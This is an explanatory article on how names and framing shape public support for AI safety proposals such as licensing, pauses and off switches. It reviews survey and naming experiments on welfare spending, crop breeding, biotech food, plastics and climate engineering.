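# How names and framing affect public acceptance of AI alignment and safety proposals

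## What naming and framing effects are and how they are measured

Researchers who study names and framing test whether an AI safety proposal wins more support under one name than another, and whether any difference matters outside surveys. Many people first see a technical proposal as a short phrase in a headline or poll, before they read any details (if they ever do), so the phrase could sway them. But it could also matter very little once they learn what the measure costs and who backs it.

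AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. Most of that work is technical, and the public rarely gets a say in it directly. An AI safety proposal is any public measure meant to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm comes from a misaligned system or from a person misusing an obedient one. The main kinds are:

- Testing before release would oblige developers to check a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it.
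- Licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before it trains or sells the most capable systems.
- A required off switch would oblige developers and operators to keep a working means of shutting a system down.
- Reporting rules would make developers disclose their safety plans and any serious accidents.
- A pause would stop the training or release of systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition.
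- A treaty would bind several countries to common limits, so that none of them gains by racing ahead of the others.

Any of these proposals could go by several names. A pause might be called a "moratorium" or a "ban", and people may not take those words to mean the same thing.

### Names, equivalence frames and emphasis frames

A naming effect is a difference in people's responses caused by changing only the name of a thing. Suppose two groups read the same paragraph about a rule that lets a regulator shut down an AI system, but one group sees it under the heading "off switch" and the other under "emergency stop". If the groups' support for the rule differs by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference, perhaps by leading readers to group the rule with familiar things they already liked or disliked (categorization, followed by attitude extension).

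A framing effect is broader than a naming effect and comes from changing how a communicator describes a thing or which considerations the description stresses. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, sets out the usual division. Equivalence frames state the same facts in different words, such as 90% survival and 10% mortality. Emphasis frames stress different considerations, such as the moral and the economic consequences of homelessness, and so differ in content.

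Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example of equivalence framing, the disease problem, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the sure option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two options described in terms of deaths. Under the programme, 400 people would die, and the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the sure option, a drop of 50 percentage points.

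The two descriptions are not always fully equivalent. A listener can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which leaves some hope for the other 400, while "400 people will die" leaves none. That reading cannot explain every case, since similar effects occur when one description implies the other, as with the chances of surviving and of dying in an operation. The choice of description can also convey information. Brugman notes that a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters favour a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, gives listeners a hint about the speaker's own view. It is not irrational for listeners to respond to that hint.

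Emphasis frames raise a different problem. One article on an AI pause might focus on the danger of losing control of AI, and another on the medical research that a pause would delay. If readers of the two articles disagree, they may simply have weighed different reasons, which is ordinary persuasion. This affects how much we can conclude from framing research as a whole, because in a review of political framing experiments by Brugman and Christian Burgers, only about one frame in ten was an equivalence frame, and the rest changed the content.

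A name doesn't fit neatly into either category. Researchers can't use arithmetic to show that "pause" and "moratorium" name the same policy, as they can to show that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome. To isolate the effect of a name, they have to make the two policies the same by giving both groups an identical description of what the law would do.

### The split-ballot experiment

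The basic tool for all three comparisons is the split-ballot experiment, a survey in which researchers randomly assign different wordings of the same question to different respondents. It runs as follows:

1. The researchers draw a sample of the population they want to describe.
2. They write two versions of a question that are identical except for the words under test.
3. They assign each respondent to one version at random. Age, party, knowledge and everything else then balance out between the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows.
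4. Each respondent sees one version only. People who saw both might notice the contrast and adjust their answers to look consistent.
5. The researchers subtract one group's percentage from the other's and calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

Because respondents are randomly assigned to one of two wordings, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The method does not show why the wording mattered, or whether respondents took the two versions to be about the same thing.

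### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-known example comes from the General Social Survey, which the research organization NORC conducts among American adults. Interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984 they have asked some respondents about "welfare" and others, chosen at random, about "assistance to the poor".

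Tom W. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, gives the figures for 1985. Of 762 people who heard "assistance to the poor", 64.7% said that the country spent too little. Of 719 who heard "welfare", 19.3% did. The difference is 45.4 points, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for it is

$$(0.647-0.193)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.647\times 0.353}{762}+\frac{0.193\times 0.807}{719}} = 0.454\pm 0.045$$

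or roughly 41 to 50 points. The formula treats the respondents as a simple random sample, which they were not quite, but no plausible correction would threaten a gap of this size.

*Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) shows that the gap persisted beyond 1985. Across the 15 surveys from 1984 to 2004, with about 29,300 respondents in all, it averaged 43.7 points and never fell below 38. In 2018 it was nearly 50 points, with 73.2% saying "too little" was spent on assistance to the poor and 23.6% saying so of welfare, according to *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019). *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) analysed 20,783 responses from 1986 to 2010 and found a significant effect even in subgroups as small as a fifth of the data, so the gap does not depend on one hostile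 minority. Its size does vary, however. Green and Kern's 2012 analysis, summarized in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017), found a larger gap among Republicans than among Democrats.

Less famous pairs in the same survey count against the common use of this result as proof that names are powerful. When interviewers replaced "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries", Smith found that the share saying "too little" changed by less than a point on average, although foreign aid was the least popular item on the list and had the most room to improve. "The military, armaments, and defense" did no worse than "national defense". Among the other pairs, the largest gap was 26.3 points, between "solving the problems of the big cities" and "assistance to big cities". Only the longer phrase mentions a result, so the two differ in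 content.

Researchers disagree about whether "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" differ only in name. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* treats "welfare" as simply another label for public assistance to the poor, but Smith doubted that the two were equivalent. One theory held that "welfare" was a code word for race, but in the 1984 and 1985 data racial attitudes predicted answers to both wordings about equally well, so they could not explain the gap between them. In 1984, however, people who thought their own taxes were too high were less inclined to spend more on welfare, yet slightly more inclined to spend more on assistance to the poor. Smith concluded that "welfare" also brings waste and bureaucracy to mind. The evidence for this is indirect because the survey had no questions about government waste. The link between taxes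 and welfare also disappeared in 1985, a year Smith regarded as an outlier.

A more recent null result adds to the doubt. In June 2024 YouGov asked 1,105 American adults about government aid, using the word "welfare" for half of them and "assistance" for the other half, and found no significant difference. Each half held only about 550 people, so the poll could have missed a gap of a few points, but not one of 45. Across both halves, 56% said that the government gave too little to people who are poor. The word "welfare" may have become less off-putting, but that would have had to happen in the six years after 2018. The poll also used an online panel and different questions, so it does not replicate the General Social Survey. More likely, much of the famous gap comes from the words "the poor", which name sympathetic recipients, while "welfare" on its own leaves respondents to imagine a programme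 and the people on it. If so, the General Social Survey experiment shows a very large effect of wording, but the effect of naming is uncertain.

### What a name might change

Even a clean naming effect is an effect on a particular outcome, and there are at least six possible outcomes. Comprehension is whether people know what a measure would do. Attitude is whether they feel positively or negatively about it. Stated policy support is whether they tell a pollster they favour it. Behaviour is what they do about it, such as signing a petition, giving money or voting. Salience is how much the issue matters to them when they act or vote. Policy uptake is whether a legislature, agency, company or international body adopts the proposal and carries it out.

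An improvement in one of these outcomes does not always lead to an improvement in the others. A friendlier name for AI licensing could improve attitudes while lowering comprehension, if people who like the name never learn that the law would forbid some companies to train some systems. People who feel positively about a measure may still oppose it because of its cost or because they distrust the agency in charge. Those who support it in polls may not consider it when they vote. A legislature can also ignore a popular proposal because an industry objects, or pass a little-known one because it meets no opposition.

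Some of these links have failed to appear in experiments. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, gave a national sample of Americans facts about drinking water, marine pollution, high school achievement and access to hospitals. People who read how many Americans had unsafe water, rather than how many had safe water, were more worried and angrier, and more of them thought the problem deserved government attention. Other respondents read about policies described either as reducing the bad outcome or as increasing the good one, and the description made no difference to support. The study shows that a kind of wording can affect one outcome but not another. It does not prove that extra worry fails to produce extra support, because separate respondents judged the problems and the policies.

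*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames, as they normally do when a policy is contested. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by falling back on their existing partisan loyalties, whichever side the frame favoured.

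### What each kind of evidence can show

Of the three main kinds of evidence, only experiments can isolate the effect of a name. But their conditions are artificial. Respondents usually see the wording once, with no opponent offering a rival name, and answer within minutes, so the results usually don't show how long the effect lasts.

The level of support found in a single poll depends partly on the wording of the question. In 2014, according to AP-NORC's *Inequality* (2015), 62% of Americans said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while 49% said it spent too much on welfare. Smith had warned decades earlier that a politician who saw only the results for "welfare" might think public assistance could be cut without political consequences, and that someone who saw only the results for the other wording would make the opposite mistake. Polls on AI can mislead in the same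 way. Trends in support are more reliable than the level in a single poll if the wording stays fixed, although the meaning of the words can still change. For example, "halting the rising crime rate" drew more support than "law enforcement", but the gap shrank after 1994. Smith suggests that people may have noticed that crime was no longer rising.

Histories are the only evidence about policy uptake itself, but they are the hardest to interpret. In 1996 the US Congress replaced the country's main programme of cash aid to poor families with a stricter, time-limited one. That year 58% of respondents said that the country spent too much on welfare, and 55% said that it spent too little on assistance to the poor. The name "welfare" cannot by itself explain why Congress replaced the programme, because the gap between the two wordings had been about as wide for the previous twelve years, during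 which the programme survived. The reforms may also have changed public opinion. Between 1994 and 2000 the share saying "too much" on welfare fell from 62% to 39%, and Smith and Son attribute part of the recovery in support to the reforms. But the economy was also growing strongly, and support for assistance to the poor rose as well, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the new law from the effect of economic growth.

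## Experiments that change only a technology's name

Unfamiliar technologies make a cleaner test of naming than "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", because Americans already had opinions about those programmes. Most people know only the name of such a technology when they first hear of it, so researchers can change the name without contradicting anything people already believe.

### How a name can carry an attitude

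The usual explanation for naming effects comes from categorization theory, a psychological account of how people organize what they know. People don't remember every tomato they have eaten, but they know what tomatoes in general are like. When they first meet a cherry tomato, they place it with the other tomatoes and immediately have expectations about its taste. Boersma and Gremmen (2018), in *Genomics?*, apply the same idea to technologies. On their account, a name works in these steps:

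1. A person meets an unfamiliar term, such as "genomics", with no description attached.
2. The person searches memory for something similar. Nobody can see or touch an abstract technology, so the name is the only feature available for comparison.
3. The person places the new thing in the same category as a familiar thing with a similar name, such as genetic modification. This step is categorization.
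4. The person's attitude toward the familiar thing carries over to the new one. This step is attitude extension, and it requires no knowledge of the new thing.
5. If a description arrives later, the person interprets it with the help of the category already chosen, so the first impression is hard to correct.

Boersma and Gremmen call the result "conceptual prejudice", because it resembles judging a stranger by the group they seem to belong to. They don't blame people for it, since a shopper who finds a new kind of food on the shelf can't stop to study plant science and has only the name to judge it by.

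Researchers can test this account. If attitudes carry over, people should like or dislike the new technology according to whether they like or dislike the familiar one. A name that merely sounded unpleasant would lower everyone's rating by a similar amount.

### "Genomics" and "natural crossing"

Reginald Boersma, a cognitive psychologist at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, tested the prediction on "genomics", plant breeders' term for a way to speed up ordinary breeding. Breeders cross two plants by pollination, then read the offspring's DNA to see which of them inherited the genes for the traits they want. Unlike in genetic modification (GM), nobody inserts DNA artificially, but people tend to mistake genomics for GM. *Naming is framing* (Boersma, 2018) describes a Dutch research centre with "genomics" in its name that aimed to breed crops that opponents of GM could accept. When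 it looked for partners among organic farmers, they assumed that it did GM. Explaining the difference took the whole meeting, after which the farmers changed their minds.

Boersma gave 120 students a paragraph about either traditional breeding or GM, which the paragraph called by the harsher name "genetic manipulation". Both paragraphs used the same example, a tomato plant that bears many round fruits. The students then read that there were other ways to develop new varieties. Some were given "genomics" as the only example, and the rest were given "natural crossing", a name invented for the experiment. They learned only the technology's name. They rated this unfamiliar technology on 17 seven-point questions about matters such as its usefulness, its safety and their willingness to eat the food, and then rated the familiar technology on the same questions.

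| Technology rated (average, 1 to 7) | Students who read about genetic manipulation | Students who read about traditional breeding |
|---|---|---|
| "Genomics" | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| "Natural crossing" | 5.60 | 5.25 |
| The familiar technology itself | 4.00 | 5.43 |

The name moved the average rating by about 1.3 points, a very large effect. The paragraph that the students had read mattered much less. As the researchers had predicted, "natural crossing" was rated slightly higher beside genetic manipulation. They had also predicted that the contrast with traditional breeding would make "genomics" look worse, but it was rated slightly higher there. Neither shift was statistically significant on its own.

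The researchers measured which technologies the students grouped together by showing them seven pictures of two circles, ranging from complete overlap (1) to as far apart as possible (7), and asking which best matched the relation between the two technologies. Students who had read about genetic manipulation placed "genomics" closer to it (2.69) than "natural crossing" (4.84). The order reversed for students who had read about traditional breeding, who placed "natural crossing" at 2.73 and "genomics" at 4.38.

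This shows categorization but not attitude extension. To test whether attitudes had carried over as well, the researchers fitted a straight line in each of the four groups:

$$\text{rating of the new technology} = a + b \times \text{rating of the familiar technology}$$

The slope $b$ should be well above zero where the two names seemed related and close to zero where they didn't. It was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83) for "genomics" and genetic manipulation, and students' ratings of genetic manipulation accounted for 88% of the variation in their ratings of "genomics". It was 0.68 (0.49 to 0.87) for "natural crossing" and traditional breeding, where ratings of traditional breeding accounted for 65% of the variation. In the two mismatched groups the slopes were 0.18 and 0.07, and neither differed reliably from zero. These results also rule out the possibility that some students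 simply rated everything highly, because that would have produced a positive slope in all four groups.

However, the groups were small, with 29 to 32 students each. The slope of 0.18 for "genomics" and traditional breeding has a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.61, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. The questionnaire also had no "don't know" option, and the instructions told students to answer even if they knew little about the technology. The researchers defend this by arguing that a shopper choosing between two tomatoes has to make some judgement. But someone who hears about an unfamiliar policy on the news can have no opinion, and the experiment can't show how many students would have chosen "don't know".

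The word "genomics" didn't provoke hostility either. These students were neutral about genetic manipulation, and so about genomics. If attitude extension is at work, the name should do more harm where people feel more strongly about GM. Boersma tested this with a similar study in the Netherlands and in Ukraine, where GM food was far more controversial. Ukrainians rated both GM and genomics more favourably when the researchers presented GM as a way to make biofuel instead of food. In the Netherlands the purpose made no difference to either rating. That fits the theory, though Ukrainians may also have preferred genomics for fuel regardless of their views on GM.

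### When people also read a description

Students who knew only a name had no reason to think that "genomics" and "natural crossing" were the same technology, so they could reasonably rate them differently. The three experiments in *The elephant in the room*, which also form a chapter of Boersma's thesis, therefore gave Dutch adults from an online panel a description as well. Only the method's name varied, and everyone read that breeders cross two plants and then check the new plant's DNA for the genes responsible for the desired traits.

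| Experiment | Participants | "Genomics" | "Natural crossing" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants also had to remember an eight-digit number | 218 | 4.04 | 5.21 | 1.17 |
| No memory task | 228 | 4.20 | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| Name given after the description | 226 | 4.21 | 4.98 | 0.77 |

The name therefore still mattered even when participants had read a description. The differences were roughly 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 standard deviations. The memory task was meant to imitate the distractions of daily life. The larger difference in that experiment might mean that distracted people rely more on names, but the increase is small enough to be chance. The last experiment tested whether the name works by directing readers' attention to the parts of the text that match it. Giving the name only at the end barely changed the result, although some participants may have looked ahead because the name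 was on the same page.

The description was only three sentences long and presented the technology as sharing features with both GM and traditional breeding. Boersma chose it to resemble the little information an ordinary reader could find online. The result shows that a short, balanced text doesn't cancel the effect of a name. Explanation did work for the organic farmers, but it took a whole meeting.

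The evidence for attitude extension is also more uneven here than in the student experiment. Ratings of GM predicted ratings of "genomics" in all three experiments, with slopes of 0.74, 0.65 and 0.79, but ratings of traditional breeding predicted ratings of "natural crossing" only in the third. Boersma suggests that nearly everybody likes traditional breeding, which leaves too little variation to reveal a link. Alternatively, the word "natural" may appeal to people whatever they compare the technology with. Boersma notes that people regard natural food as healthier and safer. No version of the experiment used a name such as "crossing" without "natural", so both explanations remain possible.

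### Food names that mention genes

Chinese labelling rules require the word "transgenic" for GM products, while American rules now use "bioengineered". *Never use genes* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four names in an online experiment with 1,217 Chinese participants in May 2024. Each participant answered questions about only one name, and the wording was otherwise identical. One name was "biotechnology food". The other three all mention genes in Chinese: "transgenic food", "genetically modified food" and "genetic engineering food".

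| Outcome | Biotechnology food | Transgenic food | Genetically modified food | Genetic engineering food | Variation due to the name (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 3.86 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 5.4% |
| Perceived benefits (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 3.79 | 3.63 | 3.93 | 9.3% |
| Perceived risk (1 to 10) | 5.46 | 6.39 | 6.42 | 6.16 | 2.6% |
| Perceived naturalness (1 to 10) | 4.89 | 3.54 | 3.51 | 3.55 | 5.3% |

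"Biotechnology food" did better than each of the other names on every outcome. Its advantage in acceptance was 0.8 to 0.9 points, a little over half a standard deviation, which moved the average from just below neutral to somewhat above it. The three names that mention genes didn't differ significantly from one another on any outcome. With about 300 people per name, the experiment could have missed a difference in acceptance between them of up to roughly 0.4 points, but not one close to the advantage of "biotechnology food".

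Earlier American studies also favored "biotechnology". According to Jia and colleagues, a 2003 national study by Hallman and colleagues found that the word had more positive associations for Americans than either "genetic engineering" or "genetic modification". *Genetic engineering, genetic modification, or agricultural biotechnology* (Zahry and Besley, 2019) compared the same three kinds of term on outcomes that included perceived risk, dread and support for the technology. "Agricultural biotechnology" attracted the most support, but "genetic engineering" also did better than "genetic modification" on several outcomes, a distinction the Chinese participants did not make. The reason for this difference is hard to identify because the studies differ in language, date and sample, but a ranking of names from one country is a poor guide to how they will rank in another.

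The name's effect on perceived risk varied with how much people cared about naturalness. Jia and colleagues asked participants how much they valued natural food and worried about human interference with nature. Among those who cared most, "biotechnology food" lowered perceived risk by 1.2 points compared with the other names. Among those who cared least, the difference in risk wasn't significant, although the name still raised perceived benefits by 0.9 points. The questions on naturalness didn't form a very consistent scale, and participants answered them after rating the food, so the name might have affected those answers.

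In the Chinese experiment, knowledge of genetics didn't significantly change the effect of the name on perceived risk or benefits. This is surprising if people rely on names because they know nothing else about a technology. A likely explanation is that the Chinese experiment measured something slightly different from the Dutch ones. "Genomics" was new to nearly all of Boersma's students, so they had to guess what it resembled. "Transgenic" is well known in China and has a bad reputation, so participants could recall an opinion they already held. If so, "biotechnology food" did better mainly because it didn't remind them of the controversy.

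The researchers also estimated that, for a typical participant, 0.74 points of the name's advantage came through perceived benefits and only 0.06 through perceived risk. These estimates don't establish that a good name works by making benefits more visible, because participants rated benefits and acceptance in the same survey. Jia and colleagues also describe the same answer scale for both, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The two measures may overlap so much that one predicts the other.

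The sample was young and well educated. About 60% of participants were between 26 and 36, fewer than 7% were 48 or older, and about two-thirds had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Jia and colleagues also warn that they tested only one name that doesn't mention genes, "biotechnology food". That name also differs from the others in familiarity and breadth, so the experiment can't show that the word "gene" made people respond less favorably.

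### From the name of a material to the product

Meat grown from animal cells has had a similar problem with names. In 2016 Bruce Friedrich, an advocate of the product, proposed calling it "clean meat". Boersma reports that Friedrich didn't want every conversation to begin with correcting people's assumptions. Jia and colleagues cite experiments in Singapore and China in which the name affected how consumers judged the meat. But a name like "clean meat" also makes a claim about quality, and consumers may be responding to that claim.

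Most of these experiments asked people to judge the named thing itself. Stiglbauer and Schopf (2026), in *Plastic, synthetic material, or polymer?*, asked whether a material's name affects opinions of the products that contain it. They used the German words *Plastik*, *Kunststoff* and *Polymer*, which they translate as "plastic", "synthetic material" and "polymer".

In their first study, 303 people rated the use of the material on a seven-point scale. "Plastic" averaged 3.46, "polymer" 3.97 and "synthetic material" 4.12. Participants had also written down whatever came to mind when they saw the word, which shows unusually directly how they categorized the material. Of those who saw "plastic", 56% mentioned something bad for the environment, compared with 28% for "synthetic material" and 7% for "polymer". But a fifth of those who saw "polymer" wrote that they didn't know the word or couldn't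 think of anything, which partly explains why so few connected it with environmental harm.

In the second study, 390 participants read about the material's use in green technologies such as solar panels and wind turbines. Some read a neutral text, and others read one that explained how the material makes these technologies durable and efficient. Averaged over both texts, people rated the material's sustainability at 3.2 out of 7 when it was called "plastic", 3.6 when it was called "synthetic material" and 4.7 when it was called "polymer". The favourable text raised the rating by only 0.4 points and didn't reduce the differences between the names.

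The name had no significant direct effect on what people thought of the technologies. On a ten-point scale, people's intention to use green technologies averaged 7.5, 7.6 and 7.7 under the three names. Stiglbauer and Schopf did find statistical links from the name to opinions of the material, then to opinions of the technology, and then to intentions. But the later links are correlations, and the researchers added one of them to their model after seeing the data. The direct comparison is more reliable, and it suggests that a name can change opinions of a component while barely changing opinions of the technology that contains it.

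The three words also aren't true synonyms. Cellulose, for example, is a polymer but not a plastic. Neither study specified the exact material, so participants may have pictured different substances. For this reason, Stiglbauer and Schopf say their study was not a pure test of relabelling.

### Names for climate engineering

Climate engineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for example by reflecting some sunlight into space. Researchers who compared names for it mainly tested whether people understood them. For *Public understanding of solar radiation management* (2011), Mercer, Keith and Sharp asked 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in late 2010 to define "geoengineering" and then "climate engineering" in their own words. They excluded about 7% who seemed to have looked up the answers online. Of the rest, only 8% correctly defined "geoengineering",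 compared with 45% for "climate engineering".

Much of this difference comes from the words themselves. Mercer and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained at least two of three ideas: that people change the environment intentionally, that the change relates to climate change, and that it is artificial. Anyone who knows what "climate" and "engineering" mean can come close to a correct definition without having heard of the technology. Mercer and colleagues acknowledge this and think true familiarity was closer to the lower figure. They also counted answers about changing the weather as correct, and these made up a third of the correct definitions of "climate engineering".

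The same people defined both terms, always in the same order, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. Some of them may have understood "climate engineering" better because the previous question had already made them think about the subject. The survey later measured support for the technology but didn't compare support under the two names.

Most people who misdefined "geoengineering" seem to have split the word into "geo" and "engineering" and worked out a meaning from the parts. Among them, 43% thought it had to do with geotechnical engineering, which deals with soil and rock, 17% chose environmental engineering, and 11% chose geography. Only 6% thought of genetic engineering, although that name sounds similar and has a bad reputation. A similar sound is therefore not enough to tie a new technology to an unpopular one, and the strong link between "genomics" and GM may be unusual.

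A later survey assigned the names separately. SilverLining, an American advocacy group that works on climate engineering, commissioned an online poll of 1,006 registered voters in October 2020. SilverLining's *U.S. National Survey* reports that 495 of them answered questions about "climate intervention" and 511 about "geoengineering". Both groups chose from the same list of definitions, and 57% identified "climate intervention" as a way to combat climate change, compared with 22% for "geoengineering". The published margins of error imply a true difference of about 26 to 44 points.

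That is good evidence that "climate intervention" is easier to interpret, but not that people understood what the intervention would involve. A respondent could have picked the right definition while thinking of wind farms or carbon taxes, which are also efforts to combat climate change. The correct answer also included the word "climate", which appears in only one of the two names.

The poll also asked voters to compare the two names directly. "Geoengineering" sounded harder to understand to 45% of them and "climate intervention" to 10%. (One of the group's summary sheets reverses these figures.) "Climate intervention" sounded safer to 32% and "geoengineering" to 11%, while a majority chose neither. SilverLining's *Why 'Climate Intervention' Is the Right Term for the Most Dramatic Response* uses these results to argue that others should adopt the term. However, none of the published findings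 compares support for the technology under the two names. A voter who thinks "climate intervention" sounds safer might still oppose it, because both names sound dangerous or because cutting emissions seems better.

### Shops, votes and rival names

None of these studies observed what people bought or how they voted. Boersma asked whether people would buy, eat and serve the food, but respondents could say yes without doing any of these things. Jia and colleagues point out that on a real package the name appears next to a brand, a price, nutrition claims and perhaps a competing product labeled GM-free. A voter would also know which party backed a measure and what it would cost. Any of these could outweigh a difference of one point on a seven-point scale.

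No opponent took part in the experiments either. In a public dispute, critics of "natural crossing" could say "DNA-tested crops" instead, and journalists would choose between the two names or use both. Competing names may well weaken each other, as competing frames did in Amsalem and Zoizner's review. A new name could also lose its advantage over time. After "genetic manipulation" attracted criticism, "genetic modification" and "genetic engineering" came into use as gentler alternatives, but their Chinese counterparts are now no better received than "transgenic". Showing people a name once in a survey doesn't test whether "biotechnology food" would lose its advantage too once people learned what it covered.

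The experiments are also more relevant to some AI terms than to others. People who have never heard of "AI alignment" must guess its meaning from words they know from elsewhere, as they must with "genomics". "Licence", "pause" and "off switch" are everyday words, so most people already have a rough idea of what the policy would do. Categorization should influence opinions of these policies less, although attitudes toward existing licences or bans could still carry over.

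The name people prefer may be more or less accurate than the alternative. People can tell from "climate intervention" that the subject is the climate, whereas most learned nothing useful from "geoengineering". "Polymer" was rated higher than "plastic", but more people were unsure what it was. "Genomics" led people to think, wrongly, that breeders alter genes, but "natural crossing" gives no hint of the DNA test that distinguishes the method from traditional breeding. "Biotechnology food" is correct but covers more than GM food. Ratings alone don't show whether the preferred name is the more accurate one. Boersma, who objects to treating the research as a marketing ploy, recommends that experts develop names with members of the public and then test them on a new group. That test would have to ask people what they think the name refers to, as well as whether they like it.

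## Experiments that change how a technology is described

A description gives people more information than a name does. Someone who reads that a technology works like a tree, or that it could cause droughts, has learned, or thinks they have learned, a reason to support or oppose it. Most experiments on descriptions therefore test emphasis frames, and any change of opinion they find may be ordinary persuasion. These experiments have often used climate engineering and nanotechnology, which are unfamiliar to most people.

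### Artificial trees and volcanoes

Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Like artificial trees*, tested a comparison that scientists and journalists often make. In the summer of 2013 they showed 412 people in the United Kingdom a factsheet that presented geoengineering as a third response to climate change, alongside cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Every version warned of serious and poorly understood side effects, such as changes in rainfall. Only the last paragraph varied, in which a fictional expert, "Professor North", described one technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air and another that sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

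About half the participants read that the first technology "acts like an artificial tree by breathing in carbon dioxide" and that the second would "imitate the effect of a volcano" (eruptions temporarily cool the Earth). The others read that the first used "a chemical process and large industrial machinery" and that the second would "inject" particles, also called aerosols. Both groups then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would support geoengineering as a response to climate change.

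Support was slightly higher among those who read the natural analogies, and the difference was statistically significant, with F(1, 408) = 4.5. That statistic also gives the share of the variation in support that the wording accounts for:

$$\eta^2=\frac{4.5}{4.5+408}\approx 0.011$$

About 1% of the variation corresponds to a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The advantage of "biotechnology food" over "transgenic food" was more than twice as large. The natural version also did better on the other five attitude questions, but Corner and Pidgeon found no significant difference when they tested the three general questions together. The finding therefore depends on a single question, although they treated it as their main outcome.

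The design also can't show that the comparisons to trees and a volcano caused the difference in support. "Large industrial machinery" is hardly neutral, and Corner and Pidgeon worry about the medical associations of "inject". The industrial wording may have lowered support while the natural wording had no effect. The volcano sentence also includes evidence that the other version lacks, that particles of this kind have cooled the planet before. A reader could reasonably support the technology a little more after learning that.

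Participants' views about nature predicted their support far better than the wording did. The more natural they thought geoengineering was, the more they supported it, and those who thought it wrong to manipulate nature supported it less. Once Corner and Pidgeon took these views into account, the effect of the wording was no longer significant. This is consistent with the analogy working by making the technology seem natural. But participants answered the questions about nature after reading the factsheet and stating their support, so some may have adjusted these answers to fit what they had already said.

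Corner and Pidgeon warn that the natural analogies, though technically accurate, may convey "undue positivity" about a technology that is still uncertain and risky. They had noticed that the organizers of earlier public workshops used the same comparisons. They also argue that if such a small change in wording has an effect, natural analogies probably have a much larger one in everyday discussion. That doesn't follow, because people also hear from critics there.

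Kaitlin Raimi, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, tested how descriptions of solar geoengineering affect support for policies to cut emissions. She told Resources Radio in 2025 that support fell among people who read that geoengineering would be a major solution to climate change, but did not change significantly among people who read that it would solve only part of the problem. She added that most studies of whether geoengineering reduces support for cutting emissions find no effect, or a small one in either direction. Still, her result suggests that a flattering description could do harm, and that researchers who test a description should also check how it affects support for related policies.

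### An American experiment that found nothing

Three years after the British study, Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner tried a similar comparison in the United States. *Fast, cheap, and imperfect* (2018) reports their survey of 1,000 people, run in October and November 2016 and mainly about the reasons people give for supporting solar geoengineering. The wording experiment is in the paper's *Online Supplemental Material*.

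All respondents read that the method would spread particles such as sulfate aerosols in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had "naturally lofted" such particles and cooled the globe by 0.5 °C. A third group also read that factories already emit such particles as a by-product. The third group's text used only the terms "solar radiation management" and "SRM", while the other two also used "solar geoengineering", so the comparison between the second and third groups mixes a change of name with a change of description.

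The description had no significant effect on whether people thought solar geoengineering should be used or wanted more research into it. It also didn't change how important they considered its speed, cost or dangers. Across the three groups, 67% supported its use and 81% supported research.

### Why the two results differ

Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, contrast these two findings, but their own experiment makes it unlikely that British people respond to natural analogies and Americans don't. In October 2022 they gave about 500 Americans a favourable text that compared the technology with volcanoes, and support rose by 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale. That is just under a fifth of a standard deviation, about the same as in Britain. However, the text also called the technology safe and cheap and promised fewer severe storms, so the volcano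 comparison may have contributed very little.

The two studies' results differ even on nearly the same question. Corner and Pidgeon asked about geoengineering "as a response to climate change", and one of the American questions was whether to use it "to help address global warming". Support for research was already so high in the American sample that a description could hardly raise it, but a third of respondents opposed use, and the volcano description didn't persuade them.

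Prior beliefs don't explain much either. People in both countries knew little about geoengineering. Fewer than 2% of the British participants claimed to know at least a fair amount about it, and 57% of the Americans were not at all familiar with it. British participants who doubted climate change were less supportive overall, but their doubts didn't significantly alter the effect of the wording. Among the Americans, party loyalty affected support whichever description people had read, with strong Republicans rating use about 0.65 points lower than strong Democrats on a four-point scale.

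The strength of the frames is a more plausible explanation. Corner and Pidgeon's participants read about two technologies, and the tree may have been what appealed to them. The American text had only the volcano, in a single sentence. It kept the chemical term "sulfate aerosols" in every version, and it named a real eruption, Pinatubo, that some readers may remember as a disaster. Mahajan and colleagues also don't report whether the sentence about Pinatubo made anyone think of the technology as natural. If it didn't, their experiment didn't test whether seeing the technology as natural affects support for it.

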